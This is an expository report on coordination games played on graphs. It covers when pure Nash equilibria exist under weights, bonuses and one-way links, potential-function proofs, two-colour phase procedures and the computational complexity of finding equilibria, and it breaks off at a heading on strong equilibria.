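# Coordination games on graphs: when pure Nash equilibria exist and how hard they are to find

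## The game and the terms needed to analyse it

Game theory studies situations in which several parties each make a choice and the result for each depends on what the others do. In a coordination game, the parties do better when their choices agree. For example, two people who want to make a video call need compatible software. Such games are simple to analyse with two players. They are also fairly simple when every player deals equally with every other, because the only stable results are then those in which all make the same choice, as McAlister (2026) recalls in *Structured Coordination Games on Planar Graphs*. The analysis is harder when the players sit on a network and each deals only with its neighbours, because a player's neighbours may disagree with one another.

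In a coordination game on a graph, each node picks a colour from those open to it and earns one unit for every neighbour that has the same colour. A *pure Nash equilibrium* is a choice of colours in which no node can earn more by changing only its own colour. Most of the theory concerns whether a given graph has such an equilibrium and how much computation it takes to find one.

*Coordination Games on Graphs* (Apt, Rahn, Schäfer and Simon, 2014) introduced the model at the Conference on Web and Internet Economics in Beijing. Bart de Keijzer joined as a fifth author on a longer treatment of the results with the same title (Apt, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2015), which the *International Journal of Game Theory* published in 2017.

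### The basic game

Take a finite graph with nodes 1 to n and no links from a node to itself. Links are two-way for now. Fix a finite set of colours and give each node i a non-empty *colour list* A_i, the set of colours open to it. Lists may differ from node to node. The game then runs as follows:

- the players are the nodes;
- every node i picks one colour s_i from its list A_i, all at the same time, which produces a colouring s = (s_1, ..., s_n);
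- node i earns p_i(s) = the number of neighbours j of i with s_j = s_i.

The everyday example in these papers is the choice of a phone provider. Suppose that calls within a provider's network are free, and that a customer calls five friends, three with provider a and two with provider b. Her payoff is 3 with a and 2 with b, so a is better. If a has no coverage where she lives, it is not on her list of available providers, and her best payoff is 2. Strangers' choices don't affect her payoff. *Coordination Games on Graphs* (Rahn, 2014), a set of slides for a talk in Amsterdam, adds the choice of a social network and of a holiday destination.

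Apt and colleagues identify three traits that together distinguish the game from related ones. The first is the *join-the-crowd property*, which means that a node never loses when another node switches to its colour. The second is local dependence, which means that only neighbours affect a node's payoff. The third is that players may have different sets of options. If some colour is on every list, all nodes can pick it, and this is an equilibrium because each node then matches all its neighbours and cannot earn more. The existence of an equilibrium therefore needs an argument only when the lists have no colour in common.

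### Weights, bonuses and one-way links

Three extensions make the model more realistic, and each changes the answers. A *weight* on a link sets the value of a match on it, so a close friend can count for more than an acquaintance. A *bonus* is a fixed payoff that a node receives for picking a certain colour, whatever its neighbours choose. It represents private taste or a provider's introductory offer. On a *one-way link* from j to i, only i gains when the two nodes' colours match.

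Apt, Simon and Wojtczak (2016), in *Coordination Games on Directed Graphs*, put all three into one payoff formula. Write w(j→i) for the weight of the link from j to i and b(i, c) for the bonus that node i gets for colour c. Then

p_i(s) = b(i, s_i) + the sum of w(j→i) over all neighbours j of i with s_j = s_i,

where the neighbours of i are now the nodes with a link pointing to i. Weights are non-negative, which preserves the join-the-crowd property, and bonuses are whole numbers from zero upwards. Setting every weight to 1 and every bonus to 0 leaves a plain count of matching neighbours again.

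*Coordination Games on Weighted Directed Graphs* (Apt, Simon and Wojtczak, 2019) returns to the phone provider example to explain why influence might run only one way. An operator may cap the number of people a customer can call for free, so two friends on the same network need not benefit equally from each other. Social influence is often unequal in the same way.

When weights are 1, bonuses are mostly a convenience, because extra neighbours can replace them. A bonus of 3 for colour c has the same effect on a node as three additional neighbours whose lists contain only c. Several constructions in this field use such dummy nodes.

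Terms vary between papers. *Network coordination game* usually has a wider sense, which Ishizuka and Kamiyama (2022) set out in *On Finding Pure Nash Equilibria of Discrete Preference Games*. Every link has its own payoff table, the two players on a link always get the same payoff from it, and each player adds up the payoffs from all its links. A table may reward mismatching instead of matching. Engineers and control theorists also study a two-choice version in which agreement on one option is worth more than agreement on the other. In *A risk-security tradeoff in graphical coordination games* (2019), a match on option x has payoff 1 + α and a match on y has payoff 1, with α above zero. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) uses the same payoffs but also allows negative α, down to −1. The premium α differs from a bonus in that a node gets it once for each neighbour it matches on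 x, and so gets none if it matches no neighbour.

Coordination games on graphs are closely related to several older models. They are *polymatrix games*, in which each player plays a separate two-player game with every other player and adds up the payoffs. They are also *congestion games*, in which players choose resources, such as roads, and the payoff from a resource depends on how many players use it. Here each resource is a pair of a link and a colour, and it gives a payoff only when both ends of the link use it, so sharing a resource helps players instead of hurting them. The most closely related models are *hedonic games*, in which players sort themselves into groups and care only about who else is in their own group. *Computing stable outcomes in symmetric additively-separable hedonic games* (Gairing and Savani, 2015) studies the kind in which a player's payoff is the sum of the weights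 of its links inside the group. Any player may join any group in these games, so if no weight is negative, a single group of all players is stable and finding a stable outcome is trivial. Negative weights make the problem non-trivial there, while in coordination games on graphs the colour lists do so by restricting which colours each player can choose.

### Equilibrium on a ring of four nodes

A small example can be used to define the remaining terms. Four nodes form a ring with two-way links 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–1, and every node has the list {a, b}. All weights are 1 and there are no bonuses. Each node has two neighbours, so its payoff is 0, 1 or 2. The 2⁴ = 16 colourings fall into four types.

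| Colouring | How many of this type | Payoffs of nodes 1 to 4 | Who gains by changing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a,a,a,a) | 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | nobody |
| (a,a,b,b) | 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | nobody |
| (a,a,a,b) | 8 | 1, 2, 1, 0 | node 4, from 0 to 2 |
| (a,b,a,b) | 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | every node, from 0 to 2 |

A *best response* of a node is a colour that gives it at least as high a payoff as any other colour on its list, given the other nodes' colours. A colouring is a pure Nash equilibrium, or *equilibrium*, when every node's colour is a best response. The ring therefore has six equilibria. Two are *consensus equilibria*, in which all nodes have the same colour, and four are *divided equilibria*, in which both colours appear.

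In the divided equilibrium (a,a,b,b), node 1 matches node 2 and mismatches node 4. If it switched to b, it would match node 4 and mismatch node 2, and would still earn 1. The same holds for the other three nodes. Since no node would gain or lose by switching, the equilibrium is not *strict*, and McAlister uses this ring as an example of one that is not. He also restates the definition of equilibrium for the case where all lists are the same. The names of the colours are then irrelevant, so a colouring amounts to a division of the nodes into groups, and it is an equilibrium exactly when no node has more neighbours in any one other group than in its own.

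An *improvement path* is a sequence of colour changes, made by one node at a time, in which each change raises the payoff of the node that makes it. The path ends at an equilibrium, when no node can gain by switching. If node 2 switches to a in (a,b,a,b), the colouring becomes (a,a,a,b). Only node 4 can then gain, and its switch produces (a,a,a,a). On this ring no improvement path has more than two moves, and every path with at least one move ends in consensus, so the ring can stay in a divided equilibrium but never reaches one from another colouring. The one-at-a-time rule matters because if all four nodes of (a,b,a,b) switched at once, they would reach (b,a,b,a) with no gain in payoff, and could alternate between the two colourings forever.

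A Nash equilibrium rules out gains only from one node changing colour alone. If nodes 3 and 4 of (a,a,b,b) switch to a together, the result is (a,a,a,a), and every node's payoff rises from 1 to 2, even though nodes 1 and 2 did not move. A *strong equilibrium* is a colouring from which no group of any size can move so that all its members gain. A *k-equilibrium* rules out such moves only for groups of at most k nodes, so a Nash equilibrium is a 1-equilibrium. The colouring (a,a,b,b) is a Nash equilibrium but not a 2-equilibrium, and therefore not strong, whereas (a,a,a,a) is strong because every node already earns its maximum payoff.

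Even with only two nodes, a Nash equilibrium need not be a strong equilibrium if the nodes' colour lists differ. Rahn gives the example of two linked nodes that share one colour and have one private colour each. When both choose their private colours, both earn 0, and neither can gain by switching alone. If they switch to the shared colour together, both earn 1.

The extensions of the game can each undo the divided equilibrium, and colour lists can make it firmer:

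- Give link 4–1 the weight 2. Node 1 now earns 1 with a and would earn 2 with b, so (a,a,b,b) is no longer an equilibrium.
- Leave the weights at 1 and give node 1 a bonus of 1 for b. The comparison is again 1 against 2.
- Make the links one-way, 1→2→3→4→1, so that each node looks only at its predecessor. Nodes 1 and 3 now earn nothing, and either would earn 1 by switching.
- Return to two-way links without weights or bonuses, but cut the list of node 1 to {a} and that of node 4 to {b}. Nodes 3 and 4 can no longer move to a together, and (a,a,b,b) becomes a strong equilibrium.

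Players may also choose colours at random, with fixed probabilities. In a *mixed equilibrium*, no player can raise its average payoff by changing its own probabilities. If every node of the ring tosses a fair coin to choose between a and b, each earns 1 on average whichever colour it takes, so this is a mixed equilibrium. Nash proved that every finite game has a mixed equilibrium. His theorem does not extend to pure equilibria, so their existence has to be established separately.

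### Proving, finding and deciding

This report distinguishes three tasks. Proving existence means showing that every game of a certain kind has an equilibrium. Deciding means determining whether a particular network has one, and finding means producing one for that network. If existence has been proved for the whole class, deciding is trivial because the answer is always yes, but finding an equilibrium can still be laborious. If some games in the class have no equilibrium, deciding is no longer trivial. Finding is then at least as hard as deciding, because a method that either returns an equilibrium or reports that there is none also decides whether one exists.

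Computer scientists measure the work a method takes by how it grows with the length of the input. A method runs in *polynomial time*, and is called "fast" or "efficient", if the number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of that length, such as its square or cube. Checking every colouring is not fast in this sense. With two colours, the ring of four has 16 colourings, but a network of 100 nodes has 2^100, which is more than 10^30.

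Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello (2011) stress in *Pure Nash Equilibria* that the choice of input matters a good deal. If the input is a table with an entry for every combination of choices, searching the whole table is fast relative to its length, because the table is so large. A coordination game on a graph has a far shorter description, consisting of the links, the lists and any weights and bonuses. Exhaustive search is hopelessly slow relative to the length of that description, so it is worth asking whether a better method exists.

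Checking a proposed equilibrium is quick, because one just counts each node's neighbours of each colour and compares. The question of whether a network has an equilibrium is therefore in the class *NP*, which contains the yes-or-no questions whose yes answers have evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Here the evidence is the colouring itself. A question in NP is *NP-complete* if every other question in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, so a fast method for one NP-complete question would give a fast method for all of NP. Nobody has found such a method. Gottlob and colleagues proved that deciding whether a game has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete for games in general, even when each player's payoff depends on only a few others. Deciding whether a strong equilibrium exists is, as far as anyone knows, harder, because so many groups might move that even a correct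 proposal is difficult to check.

NP-completeness applies to yes-or-no questions, so it does not capture the difficulty of finding an equilibrium when one always exists. The class used instead is *PLS*, short for polynomial local search. Gairing and Savani describe a problem in PLS by three fast routines: one produces a starting solution, one computes its score, and one either finds a better solution among its near neighbours or reports that there is none. The task is to find a solution that no small change improves. Such a solution always exists because the score cannot improve forever. Each step is quick, but the number of steps may be astronomical. Coordination games with two-way links can be described this way, with colourings as solutions and the recolouring of one node as the small change. The score is a potential function, a single number for the whole network that rises by exactly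 what the moving node gains.

The hardest problems in this class are *PLS-complete*. They are very unlikely to be as hard as NP-complete problems, because then every no answer to an NP question would also have evidence that is quick to check, which few researchers believe. But a polynomial-time method for any of them would settle several long-open problems, and Gairing and Savani for this reason think that no such method exists. Potential games, meaning games with a potential function, always have a pure equilibrium, but finding one is PLS-complete, as *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues, 2025) recounts. The same is true of network coordination games in the wide sense, and Ishizuka and Kamiyama note that it holds even when each player has only two strategies and at most five neighbours.

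## Two-way links: why an equilibrium always exists

If all links are two-way, every coordination game on a graph has an equilibrium, whatever the colour lists. The proof is short and also gives a fast way to find an equilibrium. For now, all links have weight 1 and there are no bonuses. A link is *matching* if its two ends have the same colour, and M(s) is the number of matching links in the colouring s. M is a potential function for the game.

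### The potential function

Suppose node i switches from colour c to colour d while every other node keeps its colour, changing the colouring from s to s′.

1. A link that does not touch i has the same colours at its ends as before, so its contribution to M does not change.
2. Before the switch, the matching links at i are those to neighbours with colour c. Their number is i's payoff, p_i(s).
3. After the switch, the matching links at i are those to neighbours with colour d. Their number is i's new payoff, p_i(s′).

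Therefore

M(s′) − M(s) = p_i(s′) − p_i(s).

When node i switches colour, the number of matching links M changes by exactly what i gains or loses, so M is an *exact potential function*. Colour lists limit the switches that i can make, but the equation holds for every switch they allow.

There are finitely many colourings, so at least one has the largest possible M. Any such colouring is an equilibrium, because a switch that benefited a node would raise M above its maximum. The same reasoning shows that a colouring is an equilibrium exactly when no single switch raises M.

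McAlister expresses this condition in terms of cuts. Links between nodes of different colours separate the colour groups, and in an equilibrium no node can reduce the number of these links by changing groups. An equilibrium is therefore the local version of the classical minimum cut, which has the fewest separating links of all divisions into a given number of groups.

### At most |E| moves

Every move on an improvement path raises the mover's payoff, and payoffs are whole numbers, so every move raises M by at least 1. Since M is always between 0 and |E|, the number of links, an improvement path has at most |E| moves, and it can only stop at an equilibrium. This holds for any starting point and any order of moves, even if the mover picks a better colour that isn't its best.

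A computer can therefore find an equilibrium by starting from any colouring and going through the nodes until it finds one that can gain by switching. It switches that node and starts another pass, stopping when no node can gain. Each pass takes time roughly proportional to the number of links plus the total length of the lists, and at most |E| + 1 passes are needed, so the method runs in polynomial time.

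Some games do need |E| moves. Take a line of n nodes in which each node can choose between a common colour a and a private colour of its own. Node 1 starts with a and the others start with their private colours. If nodes 2 to n switch to a in order, each gains 1, and the path has n − 1 moves, one for each link.

The order of moves usually matters a good deal for speed. In *Convergence in (Social) Influence Networks*, Frischknecht, Keller and Wattenhofer studied networks in which each node has one of two opinions and switches when most of its neighbours disagree. These switches are the improvement moves of the two-colour game. They built an n-node network on which a badly chosen order produces about n²/18 moves. In each phase one new node switches, and then all the nodes that moved earlier switch back, in the reverse of their previous order. Each move gains the mover exactly 1, so M rises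 as slowly as it can.

With two colours, the nodes can reach an equilibrium in at most 2n moves if they move in a suitable order. First, only nodes with colour a may switch, until none of them can gain. Then only nodes with colour b may switch, again until none can gain. Each node moves at most once per stage. In the second stage nodes only switch to a, so nodes that already have a get no new reason to leave it.

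### Total payoff

A matching link gives a payoff of 1 to the node at each end, so the total payoff of all nodes is 2M, where M is the number of matching links. When a node gains g by switching, M rises by g and the total payoff rises by 2g. The node's neighbours together also gain g, although some of them may lose. For example, a node with one neighbour playing a and two playing b gains 1 by switching from a to b. The neighbour playing a loses 1 and the other two gain 1 each, so the total payoff rises by 2.

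The total payoff therefore rises with every move on an improvement path, so a colouring with the highest possible total payoff is always an equilibrium. But an improvement path may not reach such a colouring, because it stops at the first colouring that no single switch can improve.

### The order of moves on a ring of six

A ring of six nodes, each with the list {a, b}, shows how this happens. In the starting colouring (a,b,a,b,a,b), no two linked nodes have the same colour, and any node would gain 2 by switching alone.

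| | Nodes 1, 3 and 5 move | M | Nodes 1 and 4 move | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (a,b,a,b,a,b) | 0 | (a,b,a,b,a,b) | 0 |
| After one move | (b,b,a,b,a,b) | 2 | (b,b,a,b,a,b) | 2 |
| After two moves | (b,b,b,b,a,b) | 4 | (b,b,a,a,a,b) | 4 |
| After three moves | (b,b,b,b,b,b) | 6 | no node can gain | 4 |

In the first case the ring reaches consensus, with a total payoff of 12. In the second it stops at a divided equilibrium with a total payoff of 8. There, nodes 1 and 4 match both neighbours, and nodes 2, 3, 5 and 6 each have one neighbour of each colour, so no node gains by switching.

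Once node 1 has switched to b, only nodes 3, 4 and 5 can still gain. If node 3 or node 5 moves next, only the other of the two can still gain, and its move completes the consensus on b. If node 4 moves next, play ends with the ring divided. If each mover is drawn at random from the nodes that can gain, the same network and starting colours lead to a divided ring, all-a or all-b, each with probability one third.

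### Weights and bonuses

The proof also works for weighted links if a match is worth the same to both players. M then becomes the total weight of the matching links, and a switch still changes it by the mover's gain. Apt and colleagues point out that weights may be negative, because the calculation doesn't depend on their sign.

Bonuses need one more term. Rahn and Schäfer (2015), in *Efficient Equilibria in Polymatrix Coordination Games*, prove that the following function is an exact potential:

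Φ(s) = the sum of the bonuses that nodes receive + the sum of the payoffs on the links, with each link counted once.

They prove it for any link payoffs that are the same for both ends, so the result also covers network coordination games. Total payoff counts each link twice but each bonus only once, so it is no longer twice the potential, and a selfish move can reduce it. Take a node with two neighbours that can only choose a, and give the node a bonus of 3 for b. With a, the node earns 2 and the total payoff is 4. With b, it earns 3 but both neighbours lose their match and earn nothing. The node therefore switches to b, which raises the potential from 2 to 3 and lowers the total payoff from 4 to 3.

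The potential does not have to treat the two colours alike. Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos (2026), in *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality*, analyse a game in which each node either attempts a joint task or stays out. A node that attempts the task earns 1 for each neighbour that also attempts it, but pays a cost θ for every neighbour it has, so the cost acts as a negative bonus. Up to a constant, the potential is

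(½ − θ) × (the sum of the attempting nodes' neighbour counts) − ½ × (the number of links between a node that attempts and one that does not).

If the network is connected, the second term is zero only when all nodes do the same thing, and the first is largest either when all attempt or when none does. The potential is therefore maximized only at consensus. The maximum is where all attempt if θ is below ½, where none does if θ is above ½, and at both if θ equals ½. Equilibria in which some nodes attempt and others don't can still exist as local maxima.

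The bound of |E| moves does not carry over to games with weights or bonuses. With weights, the potential can be as large as the total weight of the links, and a single move may raise it by a tiny fraction of that. The total weight can be far larger than the length of the game's description, since a weight of one billion takes only ten digits to write. On some weighted networks, improvement paths are exponentially long. Bonuses can also push the number of moves above |E|. For example, a node with no links can move twice if its three colours carry bonuses of 0, 1 and 2.

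Bonuses alone do not make paths exponentially long, though. If a node has five neighbours and its links have weight 1, it gets at most 5 from matches. A colour whose bonus is 6 higher than another's is therefore always better, and a lead of 1,000 has the same effect. Reducing all larger gaps to 6 leaves the possible moves unchanged and makes the potential's range small enough to keep the number of moves polynomial.

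### Where the proof needs two-way links

The proof depends on symmetry at one point. M contains one entry for the link between i and j. This entry must change by as much as i's payoff from the link when i switches, and by as much as j's when j switches. Both conditions hold if a match is worth the same to i and to j. McAlister's proof instead starts from half the total payoff and uses symmetry to show that the change in the neighbours' payoffs equals the mover's gain.

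Now suppose node j gets its payoff only from node k, over a one-way link, and two other nodes get theirs from j. Node j and the two nodes that depend on it have colour a, and k has colour b. If j switches to b, it gains 1, but two links stop matching and only one starts to, so M falls from 2 to 1. Because a profitable move can lower M, an improvement path may return to its starting point, and some networks with one-way links have no equilibrium.

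Neighbours can value a match differently without affecting whether an equilibrium exists. If one node values every match twice as much as its neighbours do, all its payoffs double, but it still ranks the colours in the same order. The improvement paths are therefore the same as in the symmetric game, and all of them end. Improvement paths may never end when the inequality varies from link to link.

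### Congestion games and potential games

This argument is a special case of one from 1973, when Robert Rosenthal introduced congestion games and proved that they always have a pure equilibrium. For each resource, his function adds up the payoff the resource would give to a single user, to each of two users, and so on up to the actual number of users. In a coordination game on a graph, each resource is a link paired with a colour, and it gives 0 to a lone user and 1 to each of two users. A matching link contributes 0 + 1 = 1 to the sum and any other link contributes 0, so the sum is M.

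In their 1996 article *Potential Games*, Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley defined the exact potential for games in general and proved that every finite game with an exact potential is equivalent to a congestion game. Cai and Daskalakis later applied the idea to network coordination games, where half the total payoff is an exact potential, as Rahn and Schäfer note.

### What happens when all nodes move at once

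The proof assumes that one node moves at a time. If nodes switch simultaneously, they may never reach an equilibrium. This could happen on the ring of four, and it can happen with just two linked nodes that each choose between a and b. If one starts with a and the other with b, and both switch in every round, they swap colours forever. Each node gains by switching only if the other stays put. If just one of them switched, their colours would match and the game would be in equilibrium.

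If any set of nodes may move together, there is no limit to how long play can take to settle. Frischknecht and colleagues give the example of a star whose centre has one opinion and whose outer nodes all have the other. All the nodes can switch opinions at once any number of times, and the star reaches agreement as soon as the centre moves alone.

Eric Goles and Jorge Olivos proved in 1980 that when there are two opinions and every node updates in every round, the process always reaches a point after which each node either keeps its opinion forever or switches it every round. Poljak and Sůra (1983), in *On periodical behaviour in societies with symmetric influences*, extended this to any finite number of opinions and to weighted influence, provided that any two nodes influence each other equally.

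*On Threshold Models over Finite Networks* (Adam, Dahleh and Ozdaglar, 2012) uses a construction that helps explain the two-round cycle. It makes two copies of every node, one for even rounds and one for odd rounds, and links the even copy of i to the odd copy of j whenever i and j are neighbours. In each round, the copies on one side respond to the colours on the other. Copies on the same side are not linked, so it makes no difference whether they switch together or one after another. The potential argument therefore applies to the doubled network, which has 2|E| links. If no ties occur, both sides stop changing after at most about 2|E| rounds, and the original nodes then repeat their colours every second round. A fixed rule for ties, such as preferring a to b, works like a very small bonus for a and leads to the same result.

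For the two nodes that swap for ever, the doubled network consists of two separate links, one with a at both ends and the other with b at both ends. Their swapping is therefore an equilibrium of the doubled network.

*On the Voting Time of the Deterministic Majority Process* (Kaaser, Mallmann-Trenn and Natale, 2015) states the same limit for two opinions, that the number of rounds grows at most in proportion to |E|. Frischknecht and colleagues constructed networks on which the process takes on the order of n² rounds, apart from a logarithmic factor, so the limit is nearly the best possible. Adam and colleagues prove that n rounds are enough on trees and on rings with an even number of nodes.

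## Two colours: consensus equilibria and why some equilibrium always survives

In a coordination game without bonuses, it is an equilibrium for all nodes to choose the same colour if that colour is open to every node, however many colours the game has. A game with only two colours in total always has an equilibrium, even if some nodes can choose only one colour, some have bonuses, and the links are one-way and weighted. The nodes may be divided between the colours in that equilibrium. This second guarantee does not extend to games with more than two colours.

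### When every node can choose the same colour

Without bonuses, each node in a consensus gets the total weight of the links that point to it, which is the most it can get. No node can do better, even by switching together with others, so the consensus is also a strong equilibrium. This holds for one-way links and any number of colours, as long as no weight is negative. A game has one such equilibrium for every colour that appears on all the lists.

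With bonuses, a consensus may not be an equilibrium. A customer whose three friends all use provider a will still leave for provider b if b's bonus exceeds a's by more than 3. In general, a consensus on colour c is an equilibrium as long as no node can choose another colour whose bonus exceeds its bonus for c by more than the total weight of the links pointing to that node.

Arditti, Como and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Coordination of Linear Threshold Dynamics on Directed Weighted Networks*, worked out when each consensus is an equilibrium if all nodes have the same two colours. They call a node *stubborn* if its extra bonus for one colour is greater than the total weight of its incoming links, so that its best choice never depends on its neighbours. If no node is stubborn, both consensuses are equilibria. If all the stubborn nodes favour the same colour, only the consensus on that colour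 is an equilibrium. If there are stubborn nodes for both colours, neither consensus is an equilibrium.

A single node's bonus can decide the outcome for a whole network. Arditti and colleagues give an example with seven nodes in which the links pointing to node 1 have a total weight of 3 and only node 1 has a bonus. The network has no divided equilibrium, whatever that bonus is. Nodes revise their colours one at a time, at random moments. If node 1's extra bonus for either colour stays below 3, the network reaches one of the two consensuses and remains there. If the extra bonus for one colour is always above 3, every node ends up with that colour. If the bonus can change over time, exceeding 3 for one colour and later for the other, suitably timed changes keep the network moving between the two consensuses forever. The existence results below therefore assume that bonuses are fixed.

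### The two-phase procedure

If one node can choose only blue and another only red, no consensus is possible. If links are also one-way, the potential function is not available either, and improvement paths can go on forever, even with two colours. For example, suppose the one-way ring 1→2→3→1 starts with colours (blue, red, red). Node 2 gains by copying node 1, and node 1 then gains by copying node 3, which gives (red, blue, red). Blue has moved one place along the ring, and four more such moves restore the starting colours.

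Apt and colleagues (2019) prove that the two-stage order of moves that reaches an equilibrium on two-way networks also does so here, from any starting colouring and within the same limit of 2n moves. In the *blue phase*, only red nodes may switch, and in the *red phase*, only blue nodes may. Each phase lasts until no node allowed to switch would gain by switching.

The proof that the final colouring is an equilibrium uses only the join-the-crowd property. When another node switches from red to blue, a node's payoff from blue cannot fall. Its payoff from red cannot rise, because then the reverse switch would lower it, which the property rules out. So blue never becomes less attractive relative to red as more nodes turn blue.

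Now consider the colouring at the end of the red phase.

- A blue node would not gain by turning red, since otherwise the phase would not have ended.
- Some red nodes were already red at the end of the blue phase. They had nothing to gain from blue then. Since that moment nodes have only turned from blue to red, so blue is no more attractive now.
- The other red nodes turned red during the red phase. Red paid each of them strictly more than blue when it switched. Every later move was also a switch to red, so red still pays more.

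No node can gain, so the colouring is an equilibrium. A node with only one colour on its list never moves and does not affect the argument.

As stated, the theorem covers games with weights but not bonuses, because Apt and colleagues include weights in their definition of a coordination game and assume there are no bonuses unless a result mentions them. Their proof, however, works for every two-colour game with the join-the-crowd property. Fixed bonuses preserve that property, so the result holds with bonuses too.

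The procedure is also fast. For each node, a computer stores the payoffs the node would get from red and from blue given its neighbours' current colours. Calculating these takes one pass over the links. In the blue phase, the computer keeps a list of the red nodes that would gain by turning blue. It takes a node j from the list, colours it blue and, for each link j→k, subtracts the weight w(j→k) from k's red payoff and adds it to k's blue payoff. If k is red, can choose blue and would now gain from it, k joins the list. Nodes on the list would still gain by switching when their turn comes, because their blue payoffs only rise and their red payoffs only fall.

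Each node switches at most once per phase, however large the weights, so the computer goes over each link at most once per phase. The number of arithmetic steps is therefore O(n + |E|), meaning that it grows at most in proportion to the number of nodes plus the number of links. Searching through all the nodes again before every move would take O(n² + n|E|) steps. Apt and colleagues state the O(n + |E|) bound for "a graph" without mentioning weights, but their proof updates weighted totals as described here, and bonuses only change the starting totals.

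### A network with one node fixed to each colour

An example network has seven nodes. Node 6 can choose only blue and node 7 only red, while nodes 1 to 5 can choose either colour. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a one-way ring, 1→2→3→1. The other links are 6→1, 3→4, 7→4 and 4→5. The links 3→1 and 7→4 have weight 2 and the rest have weight 1. There are no bonuses. At the start, nodes 1 and 4 are blue and nodes 2, 3 and 5 are red.

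| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Node 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | blue | red | red | blue | red |
| Blue phase first | blue | blue | blue | blue | blue |
| then red phase | blue | blue | blue | red | red |
| Red phase first | red | red | red | red | red |
| then blue phase | red | red | red | red | red |

If the blue phase comes first, node 2 turns blue to match node 1, node 3 turns blue to match node 2, and node 5 turns blue to match node 4. In the red phase, node 4 gets 1 from blue, through node 3, and would get 2 from red, through node 7, so it turns red. Node 5 then turns back to red to match node 4. There are five moves in all, two of them by node 5.

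If the red phase comes first, node 1 turns red, because node 3 has more weight than node 6, and node 4 also turns red. No node can then gain by switching to blue, so the process stops after two moves. The two final colourings are this network's only equilibria. If the nodes may move in any order, nodes 1, 2 and 3 can repeat the same six moves forever, as on the ring without fixed nodes.

### Why two colours can be ordered

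Economists call choices *strategic complements* if a higher choice by one player makes a higher choice more attractive to the others. In a *supermodular game*, a player's gain from choosing a higher option instead of a lower one never falls when other players choose higher options. Two colours fit this definition once one of them, say blue, counts as the higher. Node i's gain from choosing blue instead of red is

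g_i = (weight from blue neighbours) − (weight from red neighbours) + b(i, blue) − b(i, red).

When a neighbour j turns from red to blue, g_i rises by 2w(j→i). When any other node does so, g_i does not change.

Donald Topkis and Xavier Vives developed the general theory of equilibria in such games, using a theorem that Alfred Tarski published in 1955. The theorem guarantees that any order-preserving rule leaves at least one point unchanged. In a two-colour game, let the rule replace every node's colour with its best response to the current colouring, choosing blue in a tie. This rule preserves order because turning more nodes blue in the starting colouring never removes a blue node from the result.

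Suppose every node that can be blue starts blue, and the rule is applied repeatedly. Nodes can only switch from blue to red, so the process reaches an equilibrium after at most n rounds. Any node that is blue in some other equilibrium stays blue throughout, because it always has at least as many blue neighbours as it has in that equilibrium. The result is a *most-blue equilibrium*, whose blue nodes include those of every other equilibrium. Starting from red and settling ties in favour of red gives a *most-red equilibrium* in the same way.

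*Robust Network Targeting with Multiple Nash Equilibria* (2024) applies the same theorem to a network game with two actions and private information, and also obtains a largest and a smallest equilibrium. *Network Threshold Games* (2024) describes these two equilibria in terms of the network's structure. It rescales the links so that all nodes have the same threshold k for choosing the higher action. The nodes that choose this action in the largest equilibrium are then exactly those in the *k-core*, the largest set of nodes in which each has links of total weight at least k to the others. The k-core can be found by starting with all the nodes and repeatedly removing any that fall short, which amounts to running the red phase from an all-blue start.

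Neary's *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games* (2026) uses the two phases to study the equilibria between these extremes. His example is a line of two-way links, 1–6–2–4–5, with node 3 attached to node 2. A red match is worth 0.6 and a blue match 0.4, so a node chooses blue only if more than 60% of its neighbours are blue. The four equilibria are the two consensuses, one where only nodes 2, 3, 4 and 5 are blue, and one where only nodes 1, 2, 3 and 6 are blue.

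Nodes 2 and 3 are blue in both divided equilibria, but they can't be the only blue nodes. Node 2 would have only one blue neighbour out of three and would turn red, and node 3 would follow. Neary shows that, for any two equilibria, colouring blue only the nodes that are blue in both and then running the red phase gives the largest equilibrium contained in both. Similarly, colouring blue the nodes that are blue in either and then running the blue phase gives the smallest equilibrium containing both.

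From any starting colouring, running the blue phase before the red phase gives the equilibrium with the most blue nodes that any sequence of one-at-a-time best responses can reach, and reversing the order gives the one with the fewest. Neary assumes that nodes are never indifferent between the colours, while Arditti and colleagues prove both results with ties allowed.

The nodes may be unable to reach some equilibria between the limits. Suppose that nodes 2, 4, 5 and 6 in Neary's example start blue. The limits are then the two consensuses, so all four equilibria lie between them, but the nodes cannot reach the one in which 1, 2, 3 and 6 are blue. Node 4 turns red only after node 2 has, and after that neither node 2 nor node 3 would turn blue unless the other already had. As nodes move, the limits can only come closer together, even if several nodes move at once. If node 1 moves first and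 turns blue, the only equilibrium they can still reach is the consensus on blue.

The same reasoning applies to two-way network coordination games with two options, 0 and 1, in which each link has its own payoff table. Ishizuka and Kamiyama write the tables as costs that the players want to keep low, with C(x, y) for the cost to both ends of a link when one picks x and the other y. They consider tables with

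C(1,0) + C(0,1) ≥ C(1,1) + C(0,0),

which means that the two mismatches together cost at least as much as the two matches. When C(1,0) = C(0,1) as well, they find an equilibrium in O(n²Δ) steps, where Δ is the largest number of neighbours that any node has. When the two mismatch costs differ, they rely on a slower general method, called submodular minimization, and they leave open whether there is a faster one. In fact, the two-phase procedure is faster in both cases. The inequality says exactly that a node's gain from option 1 over option 0 does not fall when a neighbour moves from 0 to 1, and the proof needs nothing more. It therefore finds an equilibrium in O(n + |E|) steps.

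Three colours cannot be ordered in this way. Whatever the order, one colour is in the middle. If a node can choose only the middle or the top colour, and has one neighbour with the top colour and two with the bottom, it chooses the top. If the two neighbours at the bottom move up to the middle, the node gains by moving down to join them, so higher choices by its neighbours lead to a lower choice by the node.

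Ordering each node's list separately does not always help. On the one-way ring 1→2→3→1, let node 1 choose between a and b, node 2 between a and c, and node 3 between c and b. Suppose a is the higher option for node 1. Node 2 gains by matching node 1 on a, so a must be its higher option and c its lower. Node 3 gains by matching node 2 on c, so c must be its lower option and b its higher. Node 1 gains by matching node 3 on b, so b must be the higher option for node 1, which contradicts the assumption. Starting with a as the lower option leads to the same contradiction. Apt and colleagues built a three-colour game without an equilibrium around such a ring.

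### Strong equilibria with two colours

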